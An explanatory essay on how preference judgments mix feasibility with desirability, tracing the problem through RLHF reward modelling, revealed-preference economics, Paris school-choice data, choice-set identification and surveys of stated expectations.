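# Separating Feasibility from Desirability in Human Preference Judgments

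## What a preference judgment records

A preference judgment is a person's answer to the question of which of two options is better. Economists collect these answers, or infer them from what people buy and do, to work out what people value. Developers of AI systems collect them as training data from raters, who compare or score a system's outputs, and the answers shape what the system does. A single answer can mix two opinions, one about how good an option would be and one about whether anyone could achieve it.

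For example, a town library might ask an AI system for a plan to repair its catalogue after a software change introduced errors into most of its 60,000 records. The system drafts two plans, either of which it would carry out itself. Plan A is to rebuild every record from photographs of the title pages and check each one against a national catalogue. Plan B is to correct the records for the 500 most borrowed titles and put up a notice about the rest. A rater who used to work in a library thinks a fully repaired catalogue would serve readers far better than a partly repaired one. But she marks B as the better plan because she thinks nobody can get through 60,000 records without introducing many new errors. The training data record her preference for B over A but not her reason.

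### Desirability, feasibility and verifiability

Desirability is how good an option would be if someone carried it out successfully. Feasibility is whether someone can carry it out, and how likely they are to succeed. Feasibility depends on who is acting, since a rebuild may be hopeless for the rater but routine for the system. Verifiability is whether the rater can check that an option is, or was, as good as claimed.

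The rater in the library case could have had any of these doubts when she marked B:

- "I could not do this." She pictures herself at the task and gives up somewhere around the letter C. That is a fact about her, and it bears on the plan only so far as the system's limits resemble hers.
- "The system could not do this." She expects it to confuse editions and translations. She may be mistaken about that, but if she is right the library is better off with B.
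- "I could not tell whether it was done." She could check a hundred records and would have to take the other 59,900 on trust. The system could do the whole job perfectly and this doubt would remain.

These doubts all produce the same label but need different remedies. A rater who is projecting her own limits needs information about the system. A rater who doubts the system may need nothing if the doubt is accurate. A rater who cannot check the work needs better tools to do so.

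People can tell desirability and feasibility apart when they try. In an experiment described in *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment*, participants wrote freely about a personal goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and two coders sorted each statement as being about desirability ("I would earn much money"), feasibility ("it is difficult to pass the final exam") or neither. The coders agreed 88% of the time. In health research, *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* similarly separates the feasibility of a treatment, meaning whether a given clinic could use it successfully, from whether the people involved find it agreeable. The two judgments can also differ on the same item. In *Co-designing implementation strategies to promote remote physical activity programs*, people scored possible actions for priority and for feasibility, and health professionals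 had the lowest confidence in the feasibility of the actions with the highest priority.

In psychology, feasibility and desirability often appear together in construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant events and so attend more to their desirability, while they attend more to the feasibility of near events. Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, ran four preregistered tests of the theory's claim about distance and abstraction and found limited evidence for it. The distinction between feasibility and desirability holds even if that claim is wrong, because it doesn't depend on when people attend to each.

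### Revealed preference and the choice set

Economists have worked on a version of the library problem since the 1930s. Their method of revealed preference infers what people value from what they choose. If Mimi takes x when she could have had y, she reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to build the theory of consumer choice on observations of this kind, and later work showed that if a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can construct a complete ranking from them. (The basic consistency condition is that someone who picks x when y is available never picks only y from another set containing both.)

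The clause "when she could have had y" refers to the choice set, which is the options a person could in fact have chosen, or believed they could. Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of Jill, who prefers bread to a banana but takes the banana because the shop has run out of bread. An observer who thinks bread was available will wrongly conclude that she prefers the banana.

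The less an observer knows about a person's choice set, the more the observer can misjudge her preferences from her choice. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, describe the two extremes. A choice from the full menu shows that the person prefers that item to everything else on it, while a choice from a set containing only that item reveals nothing about her preferences. When the researchers studied the deductibles households chose for car collision insurance, they could explain the choices of more than three in four households only by supposing that the household had chosen from less than the full menu.

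A false belief can shrink the set of options a person chooses from as effectively as a real lack of options. In Hausman's example, Romeo takes poison because he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead. He could have eloped with her, so a naive reading of his choice is that he preferred death to eloping. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, borrows a milder example, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. Concluding that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would lead to bad predictions about what Sam will eat next. Defenders of revealed preference can reply that they only mean inferring preferences from behaviour together with assumptions about belief, and Hausman grants that nobody objects to that. But then the assumptions have to be stated. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually assume people have all the relevant information about what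 is on offer.

A rater can click on either of the two plans on her screen, but she is choosing between descriptions, and she compares what she expects to follow from each. In her mind, a fully repaired catalogue was never on offer, only an attempt at one. She still has a preference about the repaired catalogue itself, because people have preferences over things they cannot choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives lottery prizes and configurations of Paradise as examples, and *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) adds the courses of action open to a man "were he to become emperor of Rome". So the question of which plan would be better if it worked has an answer. "Which plan is better?" is a looser question, and a rater can reasonably take it to be about either the results she expects or the results if each plan worked.

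### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a three-step method of training a system to score well on a reward learned from raters' judgments.

Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two or more answers to the same request and marks which she prefers, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that even where raters used an eight-point scale, the developers reduced each rating to a binary signal before training on it. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it need not be good.

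The developers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each option a number meant to predict raters' preferences. The standard assumption linking the numbers to the answers is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two options, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' answers most probable. The formula was first used to model the outcomes of matches between players, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) says it is still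 unclear why it should be suitable for turning comparisons of text into rewards.

In the last step, the system produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the system's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they rely on the same assumption about how preferences arise.

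That assumption comes from economics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace RLHF back to revealed preference and write the common model of a noisy chooser as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $U(c)$ is the utility of choosing $c$ and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expectation, an average over what might happen, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the model is to describe a real person, the likelihoods have to be the ones that person believes. Feasibility, as the rater sees it, is therefore inside the exponent from the start. RLHF fits a single number $r$ in the place where $\mathbb{E}[U]$ stands, and people then speak of that number as what the rater values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain of just this slippage: researchers use "reward" sometimes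 for how desirable a state is in itself and sometimes for how useful it is as a means.

In much of the early work on RLHF, raters compared short clips of behaviour rather than written plans. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard assumption that raters judge only what happened in the clip, and proposes also modelling the rater's beliefs about the system's skill. To judge a plan that nobody has yet carried out, the rater has to imagine what would happen.

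Factors other than desirability and belief about success can also affect a label. According to work reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), models trained or prompted to mimic human judgments favour longer answers, and raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when the researchers had swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one. Some labels may reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a rater scoring the reply "Hi there! How can I help you?" to "Hello". Feasibility differs from these other factors because a rater has good reason to mark down a plan that will fail, whereas length alone does not justify a higher score.

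### The two plans in numbers

Suppose a full repair of the catalogue is worth 10 to the rater and a patched catalogue is worth 4. She gives the system a 0.3 chance of succeeding at plan A and a 0.9 chance at plan B, and she counts failure as worth 0. If she weighs worth by chance, as expected-utility theory recommends, she compares

$$A: 10 \times 0.3 = 3 \qquad\qquad B: 4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$$

With these as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks A with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.6})$, or about 35% of the time. If she judged by worth alone, the gap would be 6 in A's favour and she would pick A more than 99% of the time. The exact percentages depend on how noisy her choices are. If she were five times as sensitive to differences in value, she would pick A only about 5% of the time, but B is the more likely choice at either sensitivity.

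Whether she was right depends on a number she does not know, the system's real chance of succeeding at A.

| System's real chance at A | Average result of A | Average result of B (chance 0.9) | Effect of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 | loses 5.4 |
| 0.36 | 3.6 | 3.6 | none |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.6 | gains 0.6 |

If the system would succeed at either plan 90% of the time, her caution lowers the expected value to the library by 5.4, which is more than plan B is worth even when it works. If it would succeed at plan A only 30% of the time, she was right to be cautious, and a label for A would have steered the system towards a plan it usually fails to carry out.

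In this example, wrongly choosing plan B loses 5.4 in expected value, while wrongly choosing plan A loses only 0.6. A rater who thought 0.3 the most likely chance of success, but gave a one-in-five probability to 0.9, would have an average estimate of 0.42 and should pick A. This imbalance doesn't hold in general, because it comes partly from counting failure as 0. If a failed rebuild left the catalogue worse than before, at −2 say, plan A would be worth 1.6 at a 0.3 chance of success, and the case for B would be much stronger.

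### Why more comparisons do not settle it

Another rater thinks a full repair is a minor convenience, worth 3 to her, and is certain the system can do it. She agrees with the former librarian in every other respect. Both value plan A at 3, so both pick it over plan B about 35% of the time. They also both pick it 88% of the time over a plan they value at 1, and 12% of the time over a plan they value at 5. Their choices have the same probabilities whatever the rival plan, because worth and believed chance of success enter the formula only as a product. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of that product, but wouldn't show whether it came from a worth of 10 and a chance of 0.3 or from a worth of 3 and certainty.

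Economists call this a failure of identification: the data, however plentiful, cannot in principle single out one explanation. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets out the general form. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability a person gives to each possible state of the world $s$, and $u_s$ her utility in that state. Replace her beliefs with any others, $\tilde\mu$, that leave every state some chance, and rescale her utilities to match:

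$$\tilde{u}_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde{\mu}(s)}\, u_s$$

The product of each probability and its utility is unchanged, so every choice stays the same. If the librarian's probability of success doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and the utility of success halves from 10 to 5, she still behaves the same way. The probability can rise no higher than 1, and it can reach 1 in this example because failure has a utility of 0, which rescaling doesn't change.

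The resulting errors can be large. Tsakas imagines a woman who believes her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within the year. An insurer offers to pay her 100,000 dollars if he does not recover, and she will pay no more than 10,000 for the policy. If we make the usual assumption that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her offer implies that she thinks his recovery is 90% likely. In fact, she values money far more if he is well and they can spend it together. The usual assumption removes the identification problem because it fixes the utilities and leaves only the beliefs to find. It is reasonable when a person has no stake in the outcome, but a rater who cares whether the plan works does have a stake.

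Other assumptions can also let an observer infer preferences from choices. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe someone who has just seen six heads in a row and arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads; after six tails, he arranges the reverse. An observer who assumes that he commits the gambler's fallacy, and so thinks a change is due, can conclude that he prefers blueberries, but one who assumes that he simply enjoys betting on changes can conclude nothing about berries. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that in a model of choices made over time, such as whether to take paid work, an economist can recover both expectations and preferences from the choices alone. This depends on the structure of their model, and one-off comparisons between plans have no comparable structure. The more direct approach is to ask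 people what they expect, as Manski (2004) argues for doing in *Measuring Expectations*.

Some theorists have held that this doesn't matter, because every version of the person's beliefs and utilities predicts the same choices. Leonard Savage, who founded much of the theory, was less comfortable. He admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it" as long as nobody had a better approach. Tsakas replies to the theorists who dismiss the problem that people often want to know the belief for their own purposes. An employer deciding whether to extend the husband's contract needs to know what the wife really thinks of his chances, and a model that only predicts her insurance purchases will mislead the employer.

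### Storing the discount as value

Like the employer, the developers of the library's system want to use the rater's answer in circumstances she was not asked about. It was sensible for her to mark plan A down for its poor prospects when making the decision in front of her. The question is when it becomes an error to store that reduction as part of plan A's value.

One way is for the system to improve. A score of 3 that was fair when the system succeeded at A 30% of the time is badly out of date when it succeeds 90% of the time, and nothing in the reward model shows which part of the score to revise. New comparisons would help if the raters have noticed the improvement. Lambert reports that developers try to collect comparisons on outputs from the current family of models. But he adds that many new teams skip human data and use off-the-shelf reward models, along with whatever discounts the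 original raters applied.

A planning program can also err by counting the same doubt about success twice. Suppose it treats the stored scores, 3 for A and 3.6 for B, as the value of success and multiplies each by the system's real 0.9 chance of succeeding. It gets 2.7 for A and 3.24 for B, so it picks B, although A would bring 9 on average.

Whether a reward for desirability alone is enough also depends on whether anyone carries out the plans during training. Suppose the system attempts real repairs, and a reliable check earns it 10 for each full repair that succeeds, 4 for each patch that succeeds and nothing for a failure. If it succeeds at A 30% of the time and at B 90% of the time, it averages 3 from attempts at A and 3.6 from attempts at B, so training favours B even without the rater's caution. Once it can manage A 90% of the time, training favours A instead. A reward for desirability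 alone is enough here because failed attempts lower the average reward. When the reward model scores only the text of a plan, no failure occurs to lower the score. A reward for desirability alone would then favour whichever plan described the best outcome, and the rater's doubt may be the only part of the procedure that counts against a plan the system cannot carry out.

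## Pupils in Paris who leave good schools off their lists

The librarian's answer doesn't show which plans she thought possible. Applications to public high schools in Paris have better records, because they include the official score that decides which schools will take a pupil. A researcher can use the scores to work out afterwards which schools each pupil could have attended. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, used these records to compare two ways of inferring what pupils want, one that ignores which schools were possible and one that accounts for it.

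The study covers 1,590 pupils, most about 15 years old, who applied in 2013 to the 11 academic high schools in the city's southern district. Each pupil submitted a ranked list of up to eight schools. The education authority gives every pupil a score: 400 to 600 points for marks in the last year of middle school, 600 more for applying within the home district, and 300 more for pupils from low-income families. In effect, pupils then choose one at a time, highest score first, from the schools on their lists that still have places. A full school's cutoff is the lowest score it admits.

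When pupils apply, they know their marks and whether they qualify for the low-income bonus. They don't know that year's cutoffs, but they can look up earlier ones, and the 2013 cutoffs were close to those of 2012.

### Skipping the impossible

A pupil who could freely list all 11 schools would never do worse by ranking them in her true order, but she might not do better either, so her list may not show her true preferences. If her score is far below a school's cutoff, she will be assigned to the same school whether she puts that one first, puts it fourth or leaves it out. Fack and colleagues call leaving it out "skipping the impossible". In Paris she has a further reason to skip it, because the form has only eight lines.

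Pupils also leave schools off the bottom of their lists. A pupil who is sure of a place at her second choice has no reason to think hard about what to list below it, so she may leave off schools she likes quite well.

To see whether pupils really skip schools, the researchers plotted the share of pupils who listed each of the four most selective schools against how far their scores fell above or below its cutoff. Almost every pupil above the cutoff listed the school, but the share fell quickly below it. A stronger preference for academic schools among pupils with better marks could explain why the share rises with the score, but not why the line bends at the cutoff, which depends on how many places the school has and who else applied. The bend remained when the researchers controlled for distance and for results in a separate national exam that does not count towards the score.

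However, for 54% of pupils, at least one of their top two choices turned out to be out of reach. A researcher therefore can't correct the lists by assuming that everyone leaves out the schools they can't get into.

### Two ways to read the same pupil

Both methods start from the same model of what a school is worth to a pupil:

$$u_{is} = \alpha_s - d_{is} + (\text{fit between pupil } i \text{ and school } s) + \text{noise}$$

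Here $\alpha_s$ is the general appeal of school $s$ and $d_{is}$ is its distance from the pupil's home. Because distance counts at exactly −1, everything else comes out in willingness to travel: a school whose $\alpha$ is 2 higher is worth going 2 units further for. Write $V_s$ for the whole expression without the noise. In its simplest form, the chance that a pupil picks school $s$ from a set of schools $C$ is

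$$P(s \text{ from } C) = \frac{e^{V_s}}{\sum_{k \in C} e^{V_k}}$$

With two schools in $C$ this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The methods differ in which schools they put in $C$.

In one example from the paper, four schools have cutoffs of 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. A pupil with a score of 0.5 lists School 1 and then School 3, and gets into School 3.

The first method treats her list as her true favourites in order, and treats every school she left off as worse than every school she listed. She picked School 1 from all four and then School 3 from the remaining three, so the probability of her list is

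$$\frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}+e^{V_3}+e^{V_4}} \times \frac{e^{V_3}}{e^{V_2}+e^{V_3}+e^{V_4}}$$

The second method ignores her list. It uses the cutoffs to find the schools she qualified for, which are Schools 3 and 4, and assumes that she got her favourite of those. The probability of her placement is

$$\frac{e^{V_3}}{e^{V_3}+e^{V_4}}$$

On the first reading, she likes School 2 less than School 3. On the second, her placement is no evidence of how much she likes School 2, because School 2 would not have taken her. The researcher then looks for the values that make all the pupils' lists most probable on the first reading, or all their placements on the second.

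The second method can still work when pupils leave many schools off their lists, because a pupil who leaves off only schools that would have rejected her still gets the best school open to her. The method's assumption fails when she misjudges her chances and leaves off a better school that would have accepted her. Fack and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the share of pupils who miss out in this way shrinks towards zero as the numbers of pupils and places grow.

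### What the two methods found

The researchers also tried a combined method, which adds to the second method the order of the schools a pupil did list but draws no conclusion from the ones she left off. These are the estimates for the five schools with the highest cutoffs, measured against School 1, which had places to spare:

| School | Cutoff (percentile) | Pupils listing it | Lists as true rankings | Favourite among schools in reach | Combined |
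|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.71 | 80% | 5.35 | 7.28 | 5.61 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 83% | 6.84 | 7.77 | 6.57 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 92% | 7.84 | 7.25 | 6.44 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 91% | 7.33 | 6.81 | 6.24 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 39% | 1.59 | 4.46 | 4.27 |

School 11 has the best exam results in the district and the highest cutoff. It ranks fourth in general appeal if pupils' lists are their true rankings, and second if each pupil got their favourite school among those within reach. School 8 rises from eighth to fifth under the second assumption.

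School 8 shows the larger change, but only part of it can be explained by pupils leaving off schools they couldn't get into. Its cutoff was at about the 24th percentile, so roughly three-quarters of pupils scored high enough to get in, yet 61% left it off. Many of them must have had another reason, such as expecting a place at a school they liked more. School 11 fits the first explanation much better, but the evidence there is weaker because the combined estimate of 5.61 is close to the 5.35 from taking lists at face value. The uncertainty range around the combined estimate, 4.98 to 7.33, includes both of the other figures.

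The first method also predicted less well. When the researchers used each set of estimates to simulate the admissions round, the first method put pupils in the right school 22% of the time, against 38% for the second and 33% for the combined method. That comparison favours the second method because the researchers had fitted it to those same placements. In a fairer test, the methods predicted which of a pupil's top two listed schools she put first. The second method gave the right order an average probability of 62%, against 55% for the first, even though the first had been fitted to those lists and the second had not.

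### A simulation with known values

Nobody knows how much pupils in Paris value each school, so the researchers also simulated a market in which they set those values themselves. In each of 500 runs, 500 pupils could each list up to four of six schools. Only 39% of pupils listed their true favourites in order, but almost all got their favourite among the schools within reach.

One small school had a true value of 1.00. The first method estimated it at −2.08 on average and the second at 1.05. The most attractive school had a true value of 2.50. The first method estimated it at 0.23 and the second at 2.53.

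The first method's wrong estimates also varied little between runs. Their standard deviation for the small school was 0.14, against 0.58 for the second method. The first method's 95% confidence intervals for the schools' values almost never contained the true value, and adding pupils would only have narrowed them around the wrong one. The second method's intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but they were wide. Its estimates varied so much that a single study could easily put a school worth 1.00 at 0.4 or 1.6.

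The first method also exaggerated how much more abler pupils cared about a school's quality. In the simulation, the true weight on this tendency was 3.00, but the method estimated it at 9.40. Less able pupils had left the best schools off their lists because they couldn't get in, so a researcher who read the lists literally would think these pupils hardly cared about quality. This error did not show up in Paris, where the two methods gave similar estimates of how much pupils with good marks prefer schools with good results.

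The size of the error depends on the penalty for listing a school. When the simulated pupils could list any number of schools, with a penalty of a millionth of a unit for each one after the first, 79% of lists were truthful and the estimate for the small school rose to 0.57. This error is much smaller, but still large for such a tiny penalty.

### What the second method needs

A statistical test on the Paris data rejected truthful listing in favour of the weaker assumption. Fack and colleagues say this is not definitive proof, because the test relies on their model of what pupils value being correct. A wrong model could produce the same result even if every pupil had been truthful.

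The second method also needs a lot of information, since the researcher must have the scores, the placements and the cutoffs. She must also assume that tastes don't vary with scores among pupils who otherwise look alike in the data. A pupil who worked harder for her marks because she wanted to get into School 11 would violate that assumption. The separate exam results help because they let the researcher compare pupils of similar ability who had different schools open to them.

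Pupils with low scores pose a harder problem. They never get the chance to choose a selective school, so their placements are not direct evidence of how much they would like one. The researcher has to infer their preferences from those of pupils who did qualify. In Paris the low-income bonus helps, because it lifts 15% of pupils well above the cutoffs whatever their marks, though these pupils may want different things from a school than richer pupils with the same marks.

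### When nobody recorded the choice set

Most choices come without cutoffs. In the car insurance study by Barseghyan and colleagues, households chose a deductible (the part of a repair bill that the driver pays) of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The data did not show which of these an agent had offered or the household had considered. The researchers assumed only that each household had considered at least three of the five. At most two options can then have been missing, so the household's choice must be among its three favourites.

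This is much weaker than assuming that the household picked its favourite, and it leads to a range instead of a single estimate. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, the average household would pay between $62 and $307 on top of the expected loss of $100. Assuming a rule for how options drop out of consideration narrows the range. One rule gave $115 to $117 and another gave $211 to $216. These ranges don't overlap, so nearly all of the precision came from the choice of rule.

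*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) sets out the general approach. The researcher reports every value that fits the data under assumptions she is willing to defend, then shows how far each further assumption narrows the range.

People's choices sometimes suggest that they did not consider every option. The insurer charged the same to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100, although the second reduction is twice as large. A household willing to pay for the first reduction should therefore want the second too, so almost no one should prefer the $200 deductible. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Barseghyan and colleagues suppose that these households had not considered one of the neighbouring options, but a household that considered every option and miscalculated could have made the same choice.

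The method is no use if people may have considered only one option. A rater comparing two plans does this when she rules one out as impossible. The developer can still learn something by setting an upper bound on how often this happens. Suppose 35% of raters mark plan A as better, and each rater has at most a one-in-five chance of having ruled out one of the plans. The researchers' formula then puts the share who would rather have plan A's result between 19% and 44%, so a majority favours B's. If the bound is one in two, the share could be anything from 0 to 70%, and the developer can't tell which plan's result most raters would prefer.

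Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, show that three or more choices by the same person can be enough to separate what she considers from what she likes. For example, if many households buy a brand now and then, many consider it but often prefer something else. If a few households buy it nearly every time, few consider it, but those who do like it.

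The proof assumes that each person's choice set stays the same and that, given the set, her choices are independent across occasions. Three choices per person are enough if the population has few different choice sets, for example if each set contains the next smaller one. Without this restriction, five brands require up to 11 choices per person.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied this to three consecutive cereal purchases by each of 47,509 American households, with the cereals grouped into five brands. They estimated that about 40% of households considered all five brands and about 16% considered only one. When they assumed that every household considered all five, General Mills was the favourite brand in four of the five largest markets, but among households that did consider all five, it was the favourite in only one.

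Estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price changed even more. Assuming that every household considers every brand gave a coefficient of −16.11, which fits neither the households that did (−5.84) nor those that considered every brand except Quaker (−56.46).

These figures are less certain than they look. The researchers estimated each of 34 markets separately, and the markets had about 1,400 households on average. In their simulations with 2,000 households, the method found all five choice sets correctly in 64% of samples under one design and 29% under another, although it usually found at least four. The method also assumes that people sometimes choose each option they consider, so it can't distinguish a household that never buys Quaker because it dislikes it from one that has never considered it.

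### Raters leave no cutoffs behind

For an AI developer, the trouble starts with the choice set, which for a rater exists only in her head. The developer can measure how often the system succeeds at plan A, but not how often the librarian expected it to. In Paris the gap between belief and fact mattered less because real scores and real cutoffs decided the placements, even where pupils had misjudged their chances. After a rater clicks on plan B, no admissions office goes on to check whether plan A would have been open to her. (A robot that learns what people want by watching them has a similar problem, since it has to assume something about what they could have done.)

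The Paris method also relied on differences in score among pupils of similar ability, which changed what was possible for them without changing what they wanted. Ordinary preference data contain nothing comparable. A developer could create a similar difference by telling a random half of the raters how often the system succeeds, provided this changed how likely they thought the plans were to work and not how desirable they found the results.

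Repeated choices are hard to get from raters, who usually move on to a new request with new answers after each comparison. A developer could show a rater the same five plans three times, but the rater would probably remember her first answer and repeat it, so the second and third answers would add almost nothing. Cereal buyers supply the variation the method needs because they return to the shop in a different mood or with an empty cupboard.

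All of these methods also treat an option as either in the choice set or out of it. The librarian gave plan A a 0.3 chance of working. Counting the plan as in the set misreads her doubt as dislike of a repaired catalogue, while counting it as out ignores her belief that it might work. To handle an unlikely option properly, the developer needs her estimate of the chance, and the obvious way to get it is to ask her, as Manski recommends.

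The Paris approach stops counting an omitted school as a disliked one, and this part of it needs no cutoffs. A rating form could let raters mark a plan as impossible, and the developer could then leave those comparisons out of the reward model's training data instead of recording them as votes for the other plan. The developer would lose some precision, just as discarding the lists made the second method's estimates about four times as variable in the simulation. Where a rater is right that the system cannot carry out the plan, the developer would also lose her warning.

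## Asking people separately what they expect and what they want

When economists have no record of what people believed, they usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible for most decisions, because a person estimating the probabilities has the same gaps in her evidence as the economists who study her, and those economists often disagree with each other. He uses the ultimatum game, a standard laboratory experiment, to show how much depends on what people believe.

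One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money, say $100, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines selfish proposers, who maximise their own expected winnings, and fair-minded ones, who maximise the expected product of the two players' winnings. Each proposer also holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. These are their best offers:

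| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of $0, rising to 100% at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of $0, rising to 100% at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 0% for an offer of $0, rising to 100% at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer half. A selfish proposer with the second belief thinks an offer of $40 has a two-in-three chance of being accepted. She would keep $60 if it were accepted, or $40 on average, so she does better by offering $50 and keeping $50 for certain.

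If the experimenter asked proposers what they believed, she could tell the selfish from the fair-minded in the first and third rows. In the second row both types offer $50, so she would also need to change the game. For example, if the second player had to accept any offer, the selfish proposer would offer nothing and the fair-minded one would still offer half.

Researchers who are wrong about what people believe can also miss a motive entirely. *Adolescent Econometricians* (Manski, 1993) considers young people deciding whether to stay in education, where education raises earnings most for the most able. If they don't know this and all expect the average gain, the prospect of higher pay won't make the most able any keener to enrol than the rest. A researcher who assumes they do know may conclude that they don't care about money.

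Manski's remedy is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities. Surveys had long asked for expectations in words, such as whether respondents were "very likely" or "not too likely" to lose their jobs in the next year. Manski (2017) points out in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* that people mean different things by such phrases. A percentage gives them all the same scale.

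### Beliefs about contraception, measured in beans

Delavande (2008), in *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, combined stated probabilities with women's choices of contraceptive. Effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most. But 97 of the 100 women in the analysis already used modern contraception, so the study could not explain why other women use none.

In *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*, Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025) studied 584 women in southern Mozambique who lived with a husband or partner and said they did not want a child within two years. Thirty per cent were using no contraception. These women might have disliked the methods or thought they were unlikely to become pregnant.

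Each woman showed how likely an event was by choosing up to 20 dried beans, so that one bean stood for 5 percentage points. For each method she knew of, and for using none, she gave the chance of pregnancy within a year, of side effects, of her partner's approval and of several other outcomes. The researchers then modelled the value of a method $m$ to her roughly as

$$V(m) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(m) + \text{other terms}$$

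where $p_j(m)$ is her stated chance of outcome $j$ and $w_j$ is how much that outcome matters to her. The beans supply the chances, and the researchers estimate the weights from the methods women use. In the library example, only the product of worth and chance was known. Here one of the two factors is in the data.

The World Health Organization estimates the risk of pregnancy without contraception at 85% a year. Women who used no method estimated this risk for themselves at 71% on average, while those using injections estimated it at 82% and those on the pill at 84%. The model implies that correcting underestimates of the risk would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among the women who held them, and by 2.7 points overall. By comparison, removing every cost, wait and shortage would add 1.1 points.

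The women were much less accurate about implants, on average putting the risk of pregnancy with one at 25% when it is below 1%. Yet the model implies that correcting beliefs about how well contraceptives work would have a negligible effect on use, so finding that people hold a false belief doesn't show that it affects their choices.

The researchers also tested the model by changing what women believed. They told some women that 17 in 20 sexually active women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year, then asked again. Women who had put their own risk below 85% raised it by 23.5 points on average, and the share who intended to use contraception rose by 4.4 points. The model predicted a 4.8-point rise in use for a change in belief of that size. The match is encouraging, but the women were stating an intention minutes after hearing the message. Some may have wanted to please the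 interviewer, though the researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

The study also shows how hard it is to ask about wants alone. The interviewers selected women by asking whether they wanted another child and when. Miller and colleagues note that two women with the same wishes might answer differently if one expected contraception to be more expensive or burdensome. Her answer about what she wants would then include a judgment about what it would take to get it.

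### Students who like a subject expect it to pay

Stated beliefs can also mislead if people expect better results from the options they already like. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, looked for this among 488 undergraduates at New York University. The students estimated what they would earn at 30 with a degree in each of several groups of subjects, and how likely they were to graduate in each. The researchers then showed them what graduates in those subjects actually earned and asked again. Many students' estimates had been far from the real figures. On average, students had overestimated the pay of women with economics or business degrees by 31%.

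Before the students saw the figures, those who expected a subject to pay more were much more likely to plan on studying it. If one student expected 10% more from economics, relative to the humanities, than another did, her odds of choosing economics over the humanities were about 16% higher. But she may also have liked economics more. To remove the effect of liking, the researchers compared each student with herself a few minutes earlier:

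$$\text{change in log odds of a subject} = \beta \times \text{change in log expected pay}$$

with both measured relative to the humanities. A liking for economics that stays the same before and after drops out of the equation. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.15, compared with about 1.6 from the first set of answers alone. At 0.15, a 10% rise in expected pay raises the odds by only about 1.4%.

The smaller estimate is imprecise and, on its own, not clearly different from zero. Leaving out cases where students changed their expected pay by more than $50,000 raised it to 0.275. It was also about twice as large among first- and second-year students, who can change subject more easily. All these estimates are still far below 1.6. Measurement error is unlikely to explain the gap, because a separate group of students who were asked for their beliefs twice, without any new information, gave nearly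 the same answers both times.

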